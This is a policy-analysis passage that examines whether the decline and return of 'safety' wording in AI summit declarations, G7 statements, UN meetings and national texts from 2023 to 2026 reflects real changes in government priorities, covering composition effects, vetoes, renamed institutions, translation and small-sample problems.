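The word "safety" disappeared between December and 10 February, and the sources differ on who was responsible. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing by an advisory firm, attributes the new name of the Commons to the negotiations and suggests there was "external pressure". According to the Carnegie India essays by Singh and colleagues, India stayed committed to discussing safety but did not push to have it in the declaration.

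If DGA Group is right, the host wanted the word and somebody else removed it, which is the opposite of a host effect. India's first draft would probably show whether this happened. The Council of the EU labelled its 10 February copy "revised", so an earlier version exists.

### Who signed

Composition effects, the apparent shifts that come from a change in which countries are counted, are easiest to see when each government writes its own text. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, two (Nigeria and Türkiye) did not, and 64 others did. Suppose that each of these governments had also published a statement of its own at the summits it supported, with these invented shares of safety sentences:

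| Group | Countries | Safety share, 2023 | Safety share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed both | 26 | 30% | 27% |
| Bletchley only | 2 | 16% | |
| New Delhi only | 64 | | 10% |
| Average of all statements | 28, then 90 | 29.0% | 14.9% |

The average falls by 14.1 points, which looks like a collapse. It splits into three parts:

change = (B₂ − B₁) + n × (N − B₂) + m × (B₁ − L)

B₁ and B₂ are the 2023 and 2026 shares for the countries that endorsed both texts. N is the newcomers' share and L is the leavers' share. n is the newcomers' proportion of the 2026 group (64 ÷ 90), and m is the leavers' proportion of the 2023 group (2 ÷ 28). The result is −3.0 − 12.1 + 1.0 = −14.1 points. Only 3.0 points of the drop come from governments that changed their emphasis. Most of the rest comes from poorer or smaller countries that were not at Bletchley and, in this example, always cared more about other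 things.

Reporting the first part separately solves the problem for strategies and speeches, but not for joint declarations. The scores of the 26 countries that endorsed both texts all fall from +2.0 to −2.7, so the change in which countries signed on can't fully explain the drop. It may still have contributed, because 64 more governments had to accept the wording.

The change in which countries signed matters more for the return to safety. Only seven of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text also signed in Paris nine months later, and Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed without having endorsed the earlier text. The other 83 may still have the priorities they had in February. The Paris signatories also selected themselves, because a government that didn't care about frontier risks had little reason to sign. The 2026 Paris declaration is therefore evidence of nine governments' priorities,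 but only weak evidence of a global shift.

### What ninety governments could accept

When every signatory has a veto, the final wording tends towards what the most reluctant one will accept. Suppose that 29 governments would each accept some maximum number of references to safety, and that the lowest of these limits is ten. The declaration can then include at most ten. If an election lowers that country's limit to zero, the declaration can include none, even though the other 28 governments' priorities haven't changed.

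The wording of the New Delhi declaration may reflect the need to win many signatures more than a change in priorities. Its endorsers include both Israel and Iran, and both Russia and Ukraine. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, Sharma (2026) thinks such breadth usually leads to an "incessant dilution of language". India also delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures (eNCA, 2026). The think tank CEPA says the breadth was deliberate and the bar for signing was low. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, says the text mostly repeats aspirational language from past UN resolutions, which most governments had already accepted. A researcher who dates that language to February 2026 may be measuring compromises that are several years old.

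A text that everyone can accept also lets each signatory describe it differently. The United States endorsed the Leaders' Declaration at the AI Summit in India after its delegate had rejected global governance of AI outright. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

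This kind of dilution predates the summits. In 2023, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting the first international treaty on AI, the United States wanted parts of it to be optional. According to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), the drafting committee's secretariat accepted this to attract as many countries as possible, even though it meant falling below the organisation's own standards.

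The change of US president in January 2025 does not explain the loss of safety language from the 2025 Paris statement. The leaked draft dates from ten days after the inauguration, and it already used the word "risk" only once. The French drafters evidently weren't trying to suit Washington, since the draft was also full of words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests, and the United States refused to sign.

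The explanation fits New Delhi better. The declaration contains no form of the word "inclusive", although DGA Group describes inclusivity as a central theme of Modi's address. The summit had a working group on inclusion, but the matching section of the declaration is called "Access for Social Empowerment". So two words that the American administration was known to dislike disappeared from a text it then endorsed. This suggests an American objection but doesn't prove one, because "inclusive" is also missing from the 2026 Paris declaration, which the United States didn't sign.

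To test for a veto, a researcher can look for texts that the same governments signed at about the same time without the suspected objector. If the safety language in texts signed without the United States is as strong as ever, its decline in the New Delhi text reflects a real change in US priorities, not in those of ninety governments.

### Speeches, pledges and a text with seven slots

The type of text explains part of the contrast between Bletchley and New Delhi, as the gap between Modi's speech and the declaration suggested. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes an appeal made in New Delhi to place "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI". Comparing speeches from the two summits would show a much smaller change than comparing the declarations.

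Sometimes the change remains even when the genre is held fixed, though. Companies made written pledges at both Seoul and New Delhi. As IAPS describes them, the Seoul pledges required companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and hold back models that they couldn't keep below those thresholds. The New Delhi pledges, which 13 companies signed, cover publishing anonymised data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Safety from severe harm nearly dropped out of these pledges too. This is evidence that genre did not cause the change, but the host may have, since India chose the subject of the New Delhi pledges.

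Rates per 1,000 words correct for a text's length, but not for its layout. India gave each of its seven working groups a section in the New Delhi declaration, and the section "Secure and Trusted AI" has about 100 of the 915 words, or 11%. However strongly the Dutch or the Canadians felt about loss of control, they had to share those 100 words with every other signatory. The Bletchley declaration had no such sections, so safety could take up most of the text. A fair comparison would look at what governments did with the space they had, such as by comparing the New Delhi section with the single paragraph on trust and safety in the 2025 Paris statement. The Paris paragraph includes a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, which has no counterpart in the New Delhi section.

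### New names for old work

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put national security and crime first and announced a new team on criminal misuse.

Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported Kyle's statement that the institute's work "won't change" with its new name, but predicted that the institute would drop its focus on the risks of AI and turn to cybersecurity and crime. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. A written statement to Parliament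 on the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), also cited a warning that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The concern about loss of control raised at Bletchley therefore remained after the name change.

The UK's AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so its focus on safety hardly changed when "security" replaced "safety" in its name. Its attention to rights did change. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's announcement that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which are both subjects from the rights frame. A dictionary would therefore record a fall in safety that hardly happened and might miss the retreat from rights.

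Names like these can distort counts badly because officials repeat them so often. Suppose an American policy paper names the country's AI Safety Institute ten times and otherwise has four safety words and four growth words. Its log-ratio position is ln(14.5 ÷ 4.5), or +1.2. In June 2025 the United States turned that institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Using the new name in the paper replaces ten safety words with ten growth words and moves its position to ln(4.5 ÷ 14.5), or −1.2, even though its arguments are unchanged.

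The simplest test is to replace the names of organisations, events and documents with a neutral placeholder before counting. Names can lower a word's count as well as raise it. In the 2026 Paris declaration, the signatories refer to the network of national institutes by its new name, which has "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" where "safety" used to be, so the count of "safety" slightly understates their interest in it.

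Programmes can change names too. Negotiators seem to have dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Commons, now the Trusted AI Commons, while keeping most of the programme. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian research centre CPPR, describes the Trusted AI Commons as a repository of "technical AI safety resources", including benchmarks and red-teaming frameworks, which help people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Singh and colleagues describe the original AI Safety Commons in much the same way, as a shared repository for testing and evaluation.

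### Translation and machine drafting

Chinese *anquan*, Spanish *seguridad* and, usually, French *sécurité* can each mean either safety or security. Suppose China's 2021 and 2026 strategies each use *anquan* twenty times in the same ways. If one translator renders it as "safety" five times in the first strategy, and another does so fifteen times in the second, a researcher comparing the translations could wrongly conclude that China's interest in safety had tripled. Researchers can avoid this by counting words in the original language, or by having one person or program translate every text from scratch and then checking the ambiguous word by hand.

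Translation probably explains little of the difference in wording between summit texts. The Council's copies of the 2025 Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration are both marked "OR. en", meaning the original is in English. Translation is a bigger problem for national strategies and speeches at the United Nations.

Officials now also draft with language models, which use some words more often than people do. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much text in several large collections a model wrote or heavily modified. For 15,919 press releases by United Nations country teams, the estimate rose from 3.1% in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1% in the third, and reached 13.7% a year later. It was about 20% for teams in Latin America and the Caribbean.

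Their method doesn't judge single documents. It treats a collection as a mixture of human and machine writing and finds the mixture that best explains the words in it. For one word, the idea is:

observed rate = (1 − α) × rate in human text + α × rate in machine text

α is the machine's share. If people use a word twice per 1,000 words, models use it ten times, and the collection has 3.1, then α is 1.1 ÷ 8, or about 14%. A real estimate combines many words. It is also imperfect at the low end, since Liang and colleagues found 2–3% in corporate press releases from before ChatGPT existed.

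If models use "responsible" three times per 1,000 words and officials use it once, the same formula gives a rise in the rate from 1.0 to 1.27 as the machine's share goes from zero to 13.7%. In a collection of thousands of documents, that 27% rise would look like a trend even if no official had changed their mind. It is much too small to explain "risk" going from zero to 13 mentions between two summit texts. Delegations also check a declaration far more closely than country teams check their releases, which are routine publicity. But the data end in September 2024, and the machine's share has probably grown since then. Researchers can test for this effect by tracking words that models overuse and that have nothing to do with AI policy. If these rise in step with "responsible", the drafting tool is the more likely cause.

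### Five texts are five observations

Even if none of these effects existed, five declarations could prove little. If we consider only the order of the scores, five texts can be ranked in 120 ways, and four of those match the observed pattern of three falls followed by a rise. Chance alone would produce that pattern 3.3% of the time. That would be good evidence if someone had predicted the pattern in 2023, but nobody did. Commentators saw a fall and then a return, and any steady rise, steady fall, single dip or single peak would have made an equally good story. Those shapes account for 30 of the 120 orders, so random scores would produce one of them a quarter of the time.

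The number of signatures on a declaration doesn't increase the sample size. The New Delhi declaration has 92 endorsers, but it is one text from one negotiation, so it counts as one observation.

Some researchers try to get around this by resampling sentences. They draw sentences at random from a declaration, allowing repeats, until they have a new version of the same length, and then score it. They repeat this a thousand times and use the spread of the scores as the margin of error. The procedure is sound, but it measures only how much the score depends on which sentences happened to be in that text. All thousand versions have the same host, the same week of talks and the same seven slots, so the margin of error doesn't include variation between occasions, which is what matters here.

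Suppose that two declarations by the same governments with the same priorities would typically differ from their common average by 1.5 points, simply because the occasions differ. The figure is invented, since the two Seoul texts are the only good pair and one pair can't establish it. The gap of 4.4 points between New Delhi and the 2026 Paris declaration had a standard error of 1.6 when only the words counted. With the occasions included, it is:

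√(1.5² + 1.5² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.7

The gap is now 1.7 standard errors instead of 2.8, and a careful researcher would no longer call it established. Longer texts would hardly help, because even if they reduced the 1.6 that comes from limited text length to zero, the standard error would still be 2.1. Reducing it further would require texts from more occasions, with several from the same governments in each year.

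### Why the wording still carries information

Declarations still have value as evidence. Diplomats wouldn't fight over the wording if it meant nothing to their governments.

The effort the EU put into the New Delhi declaration suggests that changes in wording are rarely accidental. Although the declaration is not binding, the Commission formally announced in mid-January that it would enter talks, a working party of member states had the matter on its agenda for 22 January, and the Council's secretariat circulated two more versions in February, the second as step two of a set procedure. DGA Group adds that the EU reportedly withheld support from specific deliverables that it thought duplicated the UN's work.

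Verbs are a useful guide to how much a text commits its signatories to. In the New Delhi declaration, the signatories "take note" six times and use "committed" once. In the 2026 Paris declaration, they use "commit" or "committed" nine times and never "take note". Some of those promises bind only the companies, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported. Signing a promise is still harder than taking note of an initiative, so the change in verbs tells us more about the two occasions than the count of "safety", which is the same in both Paris texts.

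However, a negotiated word mostly reflects the bargaining that produced it. If DGA Group is right and somebody insisted on "Trusted AI Commons", then at least one government cared enough about the word "safety" to object to it, and the rest cared less about keeping it than about having a text that everyone would sign. This is evidence about priorities, but it is much narrower than the claim that governments stopped worrying about AI.

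Refusing to sign a declaration, or signing one without a major ally, is better evidence of a government's priorities than joining a broad consensus, because it is politically harder. Britain objected to the 2025 Paris statement over national security and, according to Singh and colleagues, its lack of clarity on global governance. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is weaker on both. The American position explains this change better than the wording does, since the United States also refused the first text and endorsed the second. In November 2026, Britain, Canada and Japan signed a declaration on frontier risks that the United States did not sign. For these close allies of Washington, signing it was probably harder than signing in New Delhi, so it is better evidence that they wanted what the text contains.

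## Do other official texts show the same movement as the summits?

The summit declarations come from a different group of governments each time. Other bodies keep the same members and make statements on AI every year, which removes the composition effect. The best of these for comparison is probably the Group of Seven (G7): Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part. Its leaders wrote about AI at every summit from 2023 to 2026. The chair rotates every year, so a host effect is still possible.

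### G7 leaders, from Hiroshima to Evian

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) compares the G7's AI texts up to the June 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Canada. By Kraus's reading, early enthusiasm gave way to concern after the release of ChatGPT and then returned. In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct that asks developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 wrote about both risks and benefits. The leaders' 2025 Kananaskis statement on "AI for Prosperity" does not contain the word "safety". *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) also notes that the governance of leading models was mostly absent.

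Kraus read these documents but did not measure them, and they are different types of text. A code of conduct for developers will discuss many risks in any year. The leaders' own commitments are a fairer comparison, and the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts them. The table uses figures from Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, and Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*.

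| Summit | All commitments | On AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 653 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 465 | 25 | 5.4% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 148 | 48 | 32% |
| Evian, 2026 | 172 | 10, all on the safety of minors online | 5.8% |

These shares measure salience. The list of commitments in Kirton's 2025 paper allows a simple check of framing. Five of the 25 AI commitments from Apulia use the word "risk", always about risks from AI. None of the 47 commitments in the Kananaskis AI statement uses it, although about nine would have at Apulia's rate. The word occurs once in the running text of the G7 (2025) statement, where leaders acknowledge developing countries' worries about "disruption and exclusion". That passage is about the danger of being left out of AI, which belongs with growth and inclusion.

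Kirton also sorted commitments by whether they recognised risks. At Charlevoix in 2018, the first summit with AI commitments, 21 of 24 did (88%). At Kananaskis, 8 of 47 did (17%). Canada hosted both summits and Donald Trump attended both, so neither the host country nor the American president alone can explain the difference.

But Kraus read the Charlevoix text as one of several that focused mainly on benefits, which is hard to reconcile with Kirton's 88%. Of the 23 commitments in the main Charlevoix document, about 12 are protective, covering subjects such as privacy, bias and safety research. The other 11 are about skills, women's participation, investment and adoption by companies. For Kirton's total to be right, he must have counted at least eight of those 11 as dealing with risk, though he didn't count similar promises on skills and talent at Kananaskis. If only the protective commitments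 count, the share fell from 52% to 17%, which is still a large drop but half the one he reports.

Even salience depends on how it is measured. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* reports that leaders wrote 3,927 words on digital subjects in 2023 and 2,157 in 2025, a fall of 45%. The share of their texts devoted to these subjects still rose from 13% to 43%, because the 2025 Kananaskis documents were much shorter.

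### What the leaders wrote at Evian

Before the French summit of June 2026, Scott expected the leaders to concentrate on improving AI safety, but in writing they concentrated on children. The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) uses "safe" and "safety" 11 times in about 1,000 words, close to the rate in the Bletchley Declaration. The dangers it describes are harmful content, compulsive design and chatbots that undermine young people's well-being, so counting words from a dictionary would wrongly suggest a return to Bletchley's concerns.

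The G7 leaders discussed the most advanced models in only one paragraph, in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, they ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and cyber experts to share information. The paragraph's three sentences on AI total 106 words, about 1% of the 9,161 words the leaders published at Evian. The rest of the paragraph is about quantum technologies.

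Analysts in the same research group disagreed about its value. Kirton found no commitments on AI beyond those on minors. In *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), the group's assessor gave the paragraph a B for strengthening cooperation on AI risk assessment. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) thought that the substance of the digital commitments more than made up for their small number.

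The paragraph also understates how much attention AI received. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session on the last day. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models worldwide on national security grounds. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Kirton thinks they made no general commitments on AI partly because Washington had not yet decided what it wanted from common regulation. If he is right, the near-silence reflects Washington's indecision despite intense interest in AI, and a count of words or commitments would miss that.

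### "Safe" with and without the United States

G7 digital ministers had written more about the dangers three weeks earlier, in the declaration they adopted in Paris on 29 May. The first of its four priorities is making AI secure, and the ministers recognised that malicious people might use AI for cyber-attacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Ministers at Seoul in 2024 were also more specific than their leaders, so the difference between the ministers' and leaders' texts in the Evian year may be due to rank.

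The section on these dangers is called "Promoting Secure AI" and contains neither "safe" nor "safety". But the British government's web page for the declaration, G7 (2026), lists the subject as "AI safety". Coding the summary would therefore give the opposite result from counting words in the text.

One stock phrase shows the same avoidance. At Apulia the G7 leaders wrote of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". At Kananaskis, eight months before New Delhi, they changed this to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and the ministers were still using the new version in May 2026. The signatories are the same and the phrase serves the same purpose in each text, so this change is easier to interpret than a change in totals.

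The United States approved both versions of the G7 phrase and the New Delhi declaration. This allows a rough version of the veto test proposed in the last section, which compares texts that many of the same governments accepted with and without the suspected objector.

| Text | Did the United States agree to it? | "safe", "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Paris statement, February 2025 | No | 6 |
| G7 leaders, Kananaskis, June 2025 | Yes | 1, describing a plan from 2024 |
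| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | 0 |
| G7 digital ministers, Paris, May 2026 | Yes | 6, all about minors online |
| 2026 Paris declaration, November 2026 | No | 6 |

France hosted three of the five meetings, but the word is applied to AI systems only in the two French texts that the United States did not join, so the host does not explain the pattern. If the five texts were ranked at random, the two without American agreement would rank highest one time in ten, so the pattern is only suggestive.

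Kraus writes that some American Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, which may explain objections to the word "safety". Senator Ted Cruz has complained of "so-called 'safety' standards". The objection would have to be fairly new, because three of the Charlevoix commitments that Trump accepted in 2018 mention safety. If the objection is real, counting "safety" in texts that the US government approved after January 2025 mostly measures American attitudes toward the word.

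### The United Nations

The Security Council has discussed AI at least four times since 2023. These discussions don't require an agreed text, and each government speaks for itself.

Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. In December 2024, speakers broadly agreed on closing the digital divide but argued over which forums should govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. In September 2025, when South Korea chaired, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" whose misuse could threaten humanity's existence, as summarized in the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*.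 On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on AI's risks, according to a photograph caption in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

The 2025 meeting does not fit the usual account, in which governments had stopped worrying about catastrophe by then. It took place seven months after the Paris summit and five months before New Delhi. The Council's job is peace and security, so its members would talk about dangers in any year, and South Korea had hosted the Seoul summit the year before it took the chair. Still, governments that left risk out of one text were willing to hear or speak about it elsewhere.

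This series would be easy to measure. The five permanent members attend every meeting, so four meetings should yield about 20 speeches by the same governments. According to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the December 2024 meeting had 19 speeches totaling 15,606 words, or about 820 words each. At that length, 20 speeches would total over 16,000 words, nearly four times as many as the five summit declarations together. Some of the transcripts are already machine-readable, including the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) for the third meeting.

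General Assembly resolutions are less useful for measuring a shift. The Assembly adopted its first major resolution on AI in 2024, with support from all 193 members, and its title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. Resolution 79/325 then created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Differences in wording between a resolution on principles and one that sets up institutions would be weak evidence of a change in priorities. The resolutions are more useful for interpreting the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither the panel nor the dialogue, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out. Governments had recently created the panel to advise them on AI's risks, so its absence from the declaration can hardly mean that they had lost interest in the subject.

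People from about 170 countries had collected badges by the time of the dialogue's first thematic session in July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, a minister from Gabon and a founder of the company Yellow.ai co-chaired the session and announced five subjects: social, economic, cultural and linguistic, technical, and environmental. The opening speaker said the shared goal must be to prevent a widening AI divide. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, did raise risks, though. He compared the fear of AI with the alarm over gene technology in the 1970s and 1980s, but said only a few dozen people could use that technology, while AI is in everybody's pocket.

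The organisers assigned this session the theme of development and planned other sessions in parallel, so its share of safety talk doesn't represent the whole meeting or show that the world cares more about development than safety. There is also no earlier dialogue to compare it with.

The annual General Debate would be a better series, for the reasons given earlier, but the published collections of speeches stop in 2024.

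### Parliaments, NATO and revised strategies

The AI Index count of AI mentions in parliaments was still rising in 2024, but it measures only how much attention AI gets. Kraus notes that the US Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 considered banning most state AI laws. Both debates would add to the count, so finding a turning point would require coding the position taken in each speech.

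NATO's AI strategy is a rare case of an official text that the same body later revised. According to Kraus, the 2024 revision included a section on misuse and the need for responsible behaviour. In the same month, NATO made plans to adopt new technologies rapidly. In the summary of that plan, published in 2025, NATO calls for new technology within 24 months of identifying a need and argues that moving fast in procurement inherently involves some risk. A dictionary-based count would include this as risk language, although NATO was asking members to accept risk. NATO worked on both documents at the same time, so their publication dates suggest a change of mind that may never have happened.

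The right comparison for national strategies is between a country's first version and its later ones, but the studies described earlier mostly don't make it. Faveri and Bhasin's corpus would be the obvious place to start because it keeps updated versions separate.

The United States may offer a cleaner comparison. Its 2025 AI Action Plan recommends removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. Comparing the framework before and after such an edit would show a deliberate change with almost nothing else mixed in. The removed subjects fall under rights and inclusion, so the comparison would show little about safety from severe harm.

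### China

China's leaders have tied AI's development to its control throughout the period. Three years after the "runaway horse" remark, President Xi Jinping told Trump in Washington that both countries should develop and manage AI for good and keep it "always under human control". He put development and control in one sentence, as Chinese officials often do, so his statement would fall near the middle of a scale from safety to growth.

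In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, judged its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. This is one expert's judgement of one essay. A researcher could easily test whether it reflects a wider shift or one unusually blunt author by searching every *Qiushi* article on AI since 2023 for *shikong* ("loss of control") and checking whether the rate has risen. Counting in Chinese would also avoid the problem of translating *anquan*.

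Xi expressed this concern to an American audience, and the same concern appears in *Qiushi*, which is written mainly for party members. This makes it less likely that either was just diplomatic politeness. China did not sign the 2026 Paris declaration, so a study limited to that text would leave its government out of the return to safety.

### Who agreed to what in late 2026

Official texts and meetings about AI risk came in quick succession from September 2026, and companies took part in several of them. The agreements between Trump and Xi involve only governments. The White House said the two countries had opened a channel for talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November. Company heads spoke at the Security Council, where only governments are members.

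On 30 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. No other government took part. The commitment's four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, including monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It has no enforcement mechanisms, and Trump called it "morally binding".

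The 2026 Paris declaration, six weeks later, listed states, companies and civil-society groups together. Google and Meta, which had signed in Washington, did not sign in Paris, and neither did the US government. All three must have thought the subject important, so a signature here shows which forum a government or company prefers at least as clearly as it shows its concern about AI.

The Joint Commitment also shows that AI risk can become more salient without a change in a government's position on regulation. By late September, AI risk had become so prominent in Washington that the president held a roundtable on it, but he still opposed federal legislation and praised companies' "self-policing". A scaling method that treats risk words as a sign of support for stricter control would get the American position wrong.

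Another agreement from the Trump–Xi meeting could distort word counts for years. According to the White House, the two sides will refer to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred label. A search for "AI" would miss any document that follows this rule. A dictionary that lists "superintelligence" as a safety term would be more misleading, because texts about chip sales and hospital software would be counted as a sharp rise in concern about superhuman machines.

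### Rights

In the G7's texts, rights language has changed differently from safety language. Eight of the 24 Charlevoix commitments promoted gender equality, compared with one of 47 at Kananaskis. Three of the 25 Apulia commitments mention human rights or workers' rights. At Kananaskis, only one mentions human rights, while two mention intellectual property rights. A dictionary-based count of the word "rights" would include the intellectual property mentions too.

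References to human rights did not recover in 2026. The digital ministers mentioned human rights once, in the section on children online, and the leaders' call on minors mentions privacy and safety but not rights. Kirton also counts how often leaders affirm democracy and human rights in all their documents, on any subject. He found four affirmations at Evian, compared with 20 at Kananaskis and an average of 33 at earlier summits. A table in his 2025 paper gives 14 for Kananaskis. With either figure, the rate per 1,000 words fell by a factor of at least five from Kananaskis to Evian. However, Evian's main subjects included Ebola and critical minerals, which may give leaders fewer occasions to mention democracy than the subjects of 2025 did.

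At the first Security Council meeting on AI, the United States raised censorship and repression, which are concerns about rights. The 2026 White House pledge, as Duball describes it, addresses models that break into systems and companies that fail to monitor them. Both concern dangers from AI, so a category that combined safety with rights would show no change.

### The series side by side

These series are not independent. Trump's government took part in the Kananaskis and Evian summits, the meeting with Xi and the White House pledge, and Macron hosted both Paris summits and the 2026 G7. One government's change of position could therefore appear in several rows of the table.

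| Series, and who speaks | Safety and risk language | Rights language | Turning point | Strength of evidence | Measured or read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders (governments) | Down in 2025; back in 2026 mainly for children | Down, no recovery | June 2025 | Moderate: same members, but four hosts | Commitments counted; tone only read |
| G7 digital ministers (governments) | Misuse of AI prominent in 2026, without the word "safety" | One mention | Cannot be dated from one text | Weak | Counted here for one year |
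| Security Council (governments, with company speakers) | Present throughout | Raised by the US in 2023 | None visible | Weak, but many words available | Read |
| UN Global Dialogue (governments and others) | No trend before 2027 | No trend before 2027 | None | None yet | Read |
| Parliaments (legislators) | Unknown; mentions of AI rising | Unknown | None; steady growth since 2016 | Strong for salience only | Measured |
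| NATO (governments) | Misuse section in 2024, then more emphasis on adoption | Not tracked | 2024–2025 | Weak: different kinds of text | Read |
| National strategies (single governments) | Depends on the document chosen | Cuts recommended in US guidance, 2025 | Not established | Weak | Mostly measured between countries |
| China (government and party) | Control a constant theme, stronger in late 2026 | Not tracked | Possibly November 2026 | Weak: few texts | Read |
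| White House pledge (one government, six companies) | Audits and monitoring of alignment | Absent from the reported points | September 2026 | Moderate for salience, none for regulation | Read |

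## Do the words match what governments do?

If a government means what it writes about AI safety, it should also spend money on safety, pass or enforce rules for developers, or hire people to test models. Researchers call this convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same thing, made in different ways, should move together. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who introduced the idea in 1959, added that a measure should agree less with measures of other things. A government's writing about safety should therefore follow its safety budget more closely than its supercomputer budget. If it follows both equally well, the government is probably just writing more and spending more on AI in general.

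| Sign of priority | Evidence for safety | Evidence for growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Budgets for safety institutes and model testing | Budgets for computing power, adoption and AI companies | Announcements cover different numbers of years |
| Laws | Rules for developers that take effect on time | Rules that legislators delay, narrow or drop | Laws take years, so they reflect older priorities |
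| Staff and mandates | Testers and inspectors with power to demand access | Units that promote adoption | A body's purpose can change while its budget stays the same |
| Promises kept | Published safety frameworks and test results | New data centres, training courses | Governments and companies keep easy promises first |

### The United Kingdom

Britain publishes more figures than most governments, and it has hosted, refused and signed summit texts since 2023.

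In 2023 the UK government committed money to AI before it described the spending as a safety measure. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million that spring for a taskforce on large general-purpose models, presenting it as a way to secure "broad adoption" and make the country a technology superpower. In June the government shifted the taskforce's focus to safety, and around the time of the Bletchley summit it converted it into the AI Safety Institute. A researcher coding the £100 million by its stated purpose would have labelled it growth in spring and safety in autumn.

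In Britain, a promise made in 2024 to regulate AI has not yet become law. Labour won that year's July election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and its first King's Speech repeated the intention. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and that the institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access to models before release. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), ministers now want common international standards before they introduce a dedicated law, and will pursue those standards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

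The government turned towards growth in January 2025, when it adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and renamed the institute a month later. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion for the plan, including £240 million for the institute. The UK government's one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), instead ties the £2 billion to computing capacity alone and lists up to £500 million for British AI companies separately. On either account, the government allocated at least seven times as much to growth as to the institute.

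But the institute's own budget hardly moved. The science and technology department's research plans (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation but enough to "maintain current operations". *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) calls the New Delhi summit "a clear move away from governance and safety". Britain endorsed the summit's declaration, which contains no safety words, but kept its safety institute running at nearly full strength, so the drop in safety wording greatly overstated the drop in Britain's effort.

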